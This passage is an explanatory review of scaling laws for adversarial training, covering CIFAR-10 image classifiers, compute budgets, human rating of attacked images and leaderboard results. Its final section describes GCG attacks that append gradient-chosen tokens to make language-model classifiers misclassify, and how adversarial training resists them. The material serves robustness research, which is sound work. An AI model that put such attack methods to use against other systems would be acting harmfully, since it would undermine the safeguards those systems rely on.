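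So far, the measurements favour large networks. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments with early stopping, robust accuracy was still rising slightly at 267 million parameters, well past the threshold of 154 million. Accuracy could still decline at greater widths, but the random-features model cannot be used to predict where, because its best width depends on noise and on a ratio of examples to inputs that nobody has matched to real photographs.

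## Scaling width and data together

Researchers can train many networks and fit a formula to the results, rather than derive the effects of width and data from theory. Such a formula, called a scaling law, predicts a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained on generated images, which let them vary the number of images as freely as the network's size.

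The scaling-law study used eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, and 5 to 100 million training images. The images came from three generators at seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 1.65 (most realistic) to 35.5 (least realistic). Every network was trained using TRADES with a penalty of 5. The law describes the TRADES loss on real CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step PGD attack.

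The networks have 28 to 82 layers and width factors of 4, 12 and 16. The law counts only parameters, so it treats a deeper network as equivalent to a wider one of the same size, although Gowal and colleagues found extra depth somewhat more useful than extra width.

### The fitted law

With the published constants filled in, the law for a network of *N* parameters and *D* training images is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

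The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. The last term is the loss that remains however large the network and the training set become. Lower-quality images increase the last term and shrink the second, so adding more of them helps less.

For the most realistic images, the floor is 0.561 and the numerator of the second fraction is 7.53. A network with 316 million parameters trained on 5 million images then has a predicted loss of 0.061 + 0.217 + 0.561 = 0.839. Doubling the parameters multiplies the first term by 0.85, which lowers the loss by 0.009. Doubling the images multiplies the second term by about 0.85, which lowers the loss by 0.032 because that term is larger. Either change doubles the computing time.

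The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Parameters | Images | FID | Saved by doubling parameters | Saved by doubling images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 5 million | 1.65 | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| 6 million | 10 million | 1.65 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| 6 million | 10 million | 6.79 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 6 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

Adding images helps most when a large network has few of them, while adding parameters helps most when a small network has many images or the images are poor. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a linear relation between loss and robust accuracy, in which lowering the loss by 0.01 adds about 0.75 points of accuracy. By this fit, doubling the images in the first row adds 2.4 points and doubling the parameters adds 0.7. In the last row, the gains are 1.2 and 1.8 points.

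The last row lies outside the data used for the main fit, because Bartoldson and colleagues excluded networks with under 100 million parameters that trained on more than 10 million good images. The smallest networks did worse there than the law predicts, which strengthens the case for extra parameters. The constants they published for a fit that includes these runs give the same savings of 0.024 and 0.016.

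At a fixed depth, doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters, which reduces the first term by 28%. For a network the size of a WRN-34-20, doubling the parameters gains about 0.8 points, close to the 0.7 to 0.9 points per doubling in the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 alone.

### New images and repeated images

The networks used to fit the scaling law were trained on nearly every image only once. In a run on 5 million images, about 120,000 were used twice because of how the batches divided.

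Memorising an image does not help a network that never sees it again. The network's accuracy on each new batch, measured before it trains on that batch, is accuracy on unseen images. Any gap between training and test accuracy must therefore come mainly from differences between generated images and real photographs. Accordingly, the law has no term that raises the loss as parameters or training increase, so it cannot predict a drop in accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one.

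The law does not describe ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where repeated passes through the same images first improve robust accuracy and then cause overfitting. For a WRN-28-10 that sees 50,000 perfect images once, the law predicts a robust accuracy of about 20%, though this estimate is unreliable because it is far outside the range of the fit. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the same architecture reached 54% through repeated passes over the real images before it began to overfit.

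*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), on ordinary training, adds a term for overfitting to reused data. With *D* different examples and unlimited training time, its loss, apart from any constant floor, is

$$\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{D^{\delta}}$$

The second term grows with the size of the network, so the loss is lowest at a finite size:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha a\, D^{\delta}}{\gamma c}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

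Beyond the best size, a larger network loses more from overfitting than it gains from its extra capacity. The best size increases with the amount of data.

This formula would need changes to fit the adversarial experiments, because a single rising term cannot reproduce the double descent that Rice and colleagues found when they varied model width.

### Dividing a computing budget

An adversarial training step takes about nine times as much compute as a standard one, mostly because of its ten attack steps. For the networks in the study, a whole run takes about 7,822 × *N* × *D* operations.

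Minimising the law for a fixed computing time gives the best number of parameters and images. The first grows as the 0.48 power of computing time and the second as the 0.52 power, so with four times the computing time, the best network should be about twice as large and trained on about twice as many images.

With worse images, more of the compute should go into a larger network. According to the scaling law, the best network for images with an FID of 6.79 is almost twice as large as the best one for images with an FID of 1.65, given the same compute. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the split between network size and number of images without the law, by finding which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. With their worst images, the best use of ten times the compute was a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With images of FID 1.76, it was a network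 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images.

All the estimates implied that the previous record network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. In a test using the same compute, a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the old record. A network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more compute.

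With a larger budget, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. It trained on 500 million examples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and the CIFAR-10 training set. One example in eight was a real photograph, so each photograph appeared about 1,250 times. This repetition did not prevent a record result, but it was not essential for good robustness either, since another network reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, nearly all of them new.

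### The predicted plateau

With unlimited perfect images and a network of unlimited size, the loss would fall to its floor of 0.48, which the linear conversion from loss to accuracy puts at 89.8%. For the most realistic images in the study, the floor is 0.561, or about 84% accuracy. By these estimates, more compute could add about 10 percentage points to the 2024 record, and better images could add about 6 more.

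Even approaching the upper limit would take a vast amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with unlimited CIFAR-10 data would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time.

The plateau is much less certain than the predictions for networks of ordinary size. It appears because the formula has a constant term. The estimate from the lowest loss at each level of compute uses a power law without a constant, so its predicted loss never levels off. At 10²⁵ operations and an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50, below the main law's minimum of 0.56 for images of that quality. A third version of the law, which models image quality more elaborately, gives a minimum loss of 0.52 for perfect images, which corresponds to 87%.

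The conversion from loss to accuracy is also an extrapolation. The line fits the trained networks well, but it gives accuracies above 100% for any loss below 0.34, so the relationship cannot stay linear all the way to zero loss.

### Images whose label no longer fits

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for independent evidence of a limit by asking people to classify the attacked images. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research group classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals, and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions.

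On average, the three people classified 64% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. If the people would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

The study counts an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of them, the attack had created a convincing picture of something else, so most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

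Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%. Misleading labels therefore account for about 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error. The other 19 points come from images in which the network failed to recognise an object that a person still could.

The close match between the plateau and human accuracy may be partly a coincidence. The raters did about 25 points better on the clean images, which means they got roughly one in nine wrong before any attack. This alone explains about 3 of the 9.5 points they lost. The attack also targeted this network, and attacking a different one would have produced different images. Earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, so the share of invalid images could grow as networks improve.

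The same problem can occur during training. In one example, the ten-step training attack changed an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the label was still "horse". Dong and colleagues attributed robust overfitting to such labels, and Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing these images from training as well as from testing.

### A law for compute alone

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had reached a similar conclusion about compute from different experiments. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using four Wide ResNets from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They also varied the loss, activation function, number of attack steps, training schedule, and whether the training data included a million generated images.

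They then grouped the runs by compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each group and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times \text{compute}^{0.01}$$

By this formula, ten times the compute raises accuracy from 60% to 61.4%. The exponent is given to only two decimal places, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points. The formula must measure compute in a unit larger than a single operation, because otherwise a run of 10¹⁹ operations would have an accuracy of 79%, higher than any network had reached.

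Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts a larger gain, about 3 points for ten times the compute used for the old record. They could use the extra compute to train on new images, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues never had more than a million generated images and put their extra compute into larger networks, longer training or stronger attacks. Each of these has limited benefit when the images stay the same.

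Debenedetti and colleagues also found that network size mattered more once they added generated images, while the choice of loss and the use of weight averaging, which had strongly affected accuracy, mattered less. This agrees with the comparisons in which better generated images increased a large network's lead over a smaller one.

Model size and training set size can have different effects on other kinds of robustness. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 existing vision models and reports that ten times the data reduced the success of attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. These figures do not contradict the law for CIFAR-10, because the tests use random noise, masks, corrupted images and style changes instead of PGD, and most of the variation comes from models with different training methods.

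### The best CIFAR-10 result by late 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 was still first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, with 73.71%. The second entry, MeanSparse, is the same network with an added step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack that works around the added step, so it ranks lower.

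*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse as the most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks it compares, based on its robust accuracy of 75.28%. The newest of those networks dates from 2024. The paper focuses mainly on clean accuracy, where MeanSparse is 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy with a vision transformer, ViT-L/2, which has about as many parameters as a WRN-70-16. This appears to be the highest AutoAttack accuracy that no stronger attack is known to have lowered, although the leaderboard does not list the network. They also compare the benefits of larger models and longer training, with an epoch defined as 50,000 images, real and generated together.

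| Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

A training step takes about three times as long for ViT-L/2 as for ViT-B/2, so the runs in the second and third rows used roughly the same compute. Longer training added 1.2 points and the larger network added 0.9. Doing both added 3.7 points and took about 16 times the compute.

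These runs used a fixed set of 50 million generated images. If real images made up a fifth of each batch, as in the basic recipe, the longest run used each generated image about eight times. Every accuracy in the table comes from the last checkpoint, without early stopping, so moderate repetition evidently did no serious harm. With only the 50,000 real images, a ViT-B/2 had 56.9% accuracy under PGD after 1,000 epochs, compared with 73.8% when nine tenths of the images were generated.

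Training on generated images was still the standard approach in 2026. Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to match the internal features of the diffusion model that generated the images, which improved both clean and robust accuracy.

### Adversarial training of language models

A similar trade-off between examples and compute appears in language models. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2025) turned two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a text, using gradients to choose those most likely to change the model's answer.

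Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total.

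Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, quantified this using data from eight of the Pythia models on the spam task. The number of training examples needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% or less fell with model size *N* as *N*^(−0.42), while the compute needed rose as *N*^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large needed about 38% as many examples and four times as much compute. Since the compute for the original training grows in proportion to *N*, adversarial training's share of the total fell with model size, from about 0.3% to 0.03%.

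The experimental design may partly explain why larger models needed fewer examples. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest in Canale's analysis for 5, while the training attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over each run. The large models therefore reached the strong attack after far fewer examples.

The law for images has the same pattern among large networks. To reach a loss of 0.75, or about 69.5% accuracy, a network with 122 million parameters needs about 87 million of the best images. A network with 316 million parameters needs only 49 million, but training it takes about 1.5 times as much compute. In both fields, a larger model can make up for a shortage of adversarial examples, given enough compute.

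The exponents do not carry over between the image networks and the language models. The image networks start from random weights and need millions of examples, while the language models were pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of text and need at most a few thousand adversarial examples. The measures also differ, because the attack success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

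The predicted plateau has no clear counterpart in these experiments either. The attack adds tokens but leaves the original text in place, and Howe and colleagues checked samples to make sure the correct answer had not changed. The attack also has no natural end point, as its success rate kept rising with more steps. At every model size, doubling the compute for both attack and defence favoured the attacker. This advantage shrank as models grew, so the researchers suggest that defence could eventually need less compute than attack if the trend continues.

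Larger models were more robust to unfamiliar attacks, but only to a limited extent. After training against adversarial tokens at the end of the text, the larger models also resisted tokens inserted nine tenths of the way through, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens inserted at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues tested on attacked examples that were not in the training set. Attacks on these examples succeeded less often with each further round, so they saw no late decline in robustness like that of image networks. But each round attacked new examples and targeted the current model, so the training set kept changing. These runs therefore did not test the effect of many passes over a fixed set of attacked texts.
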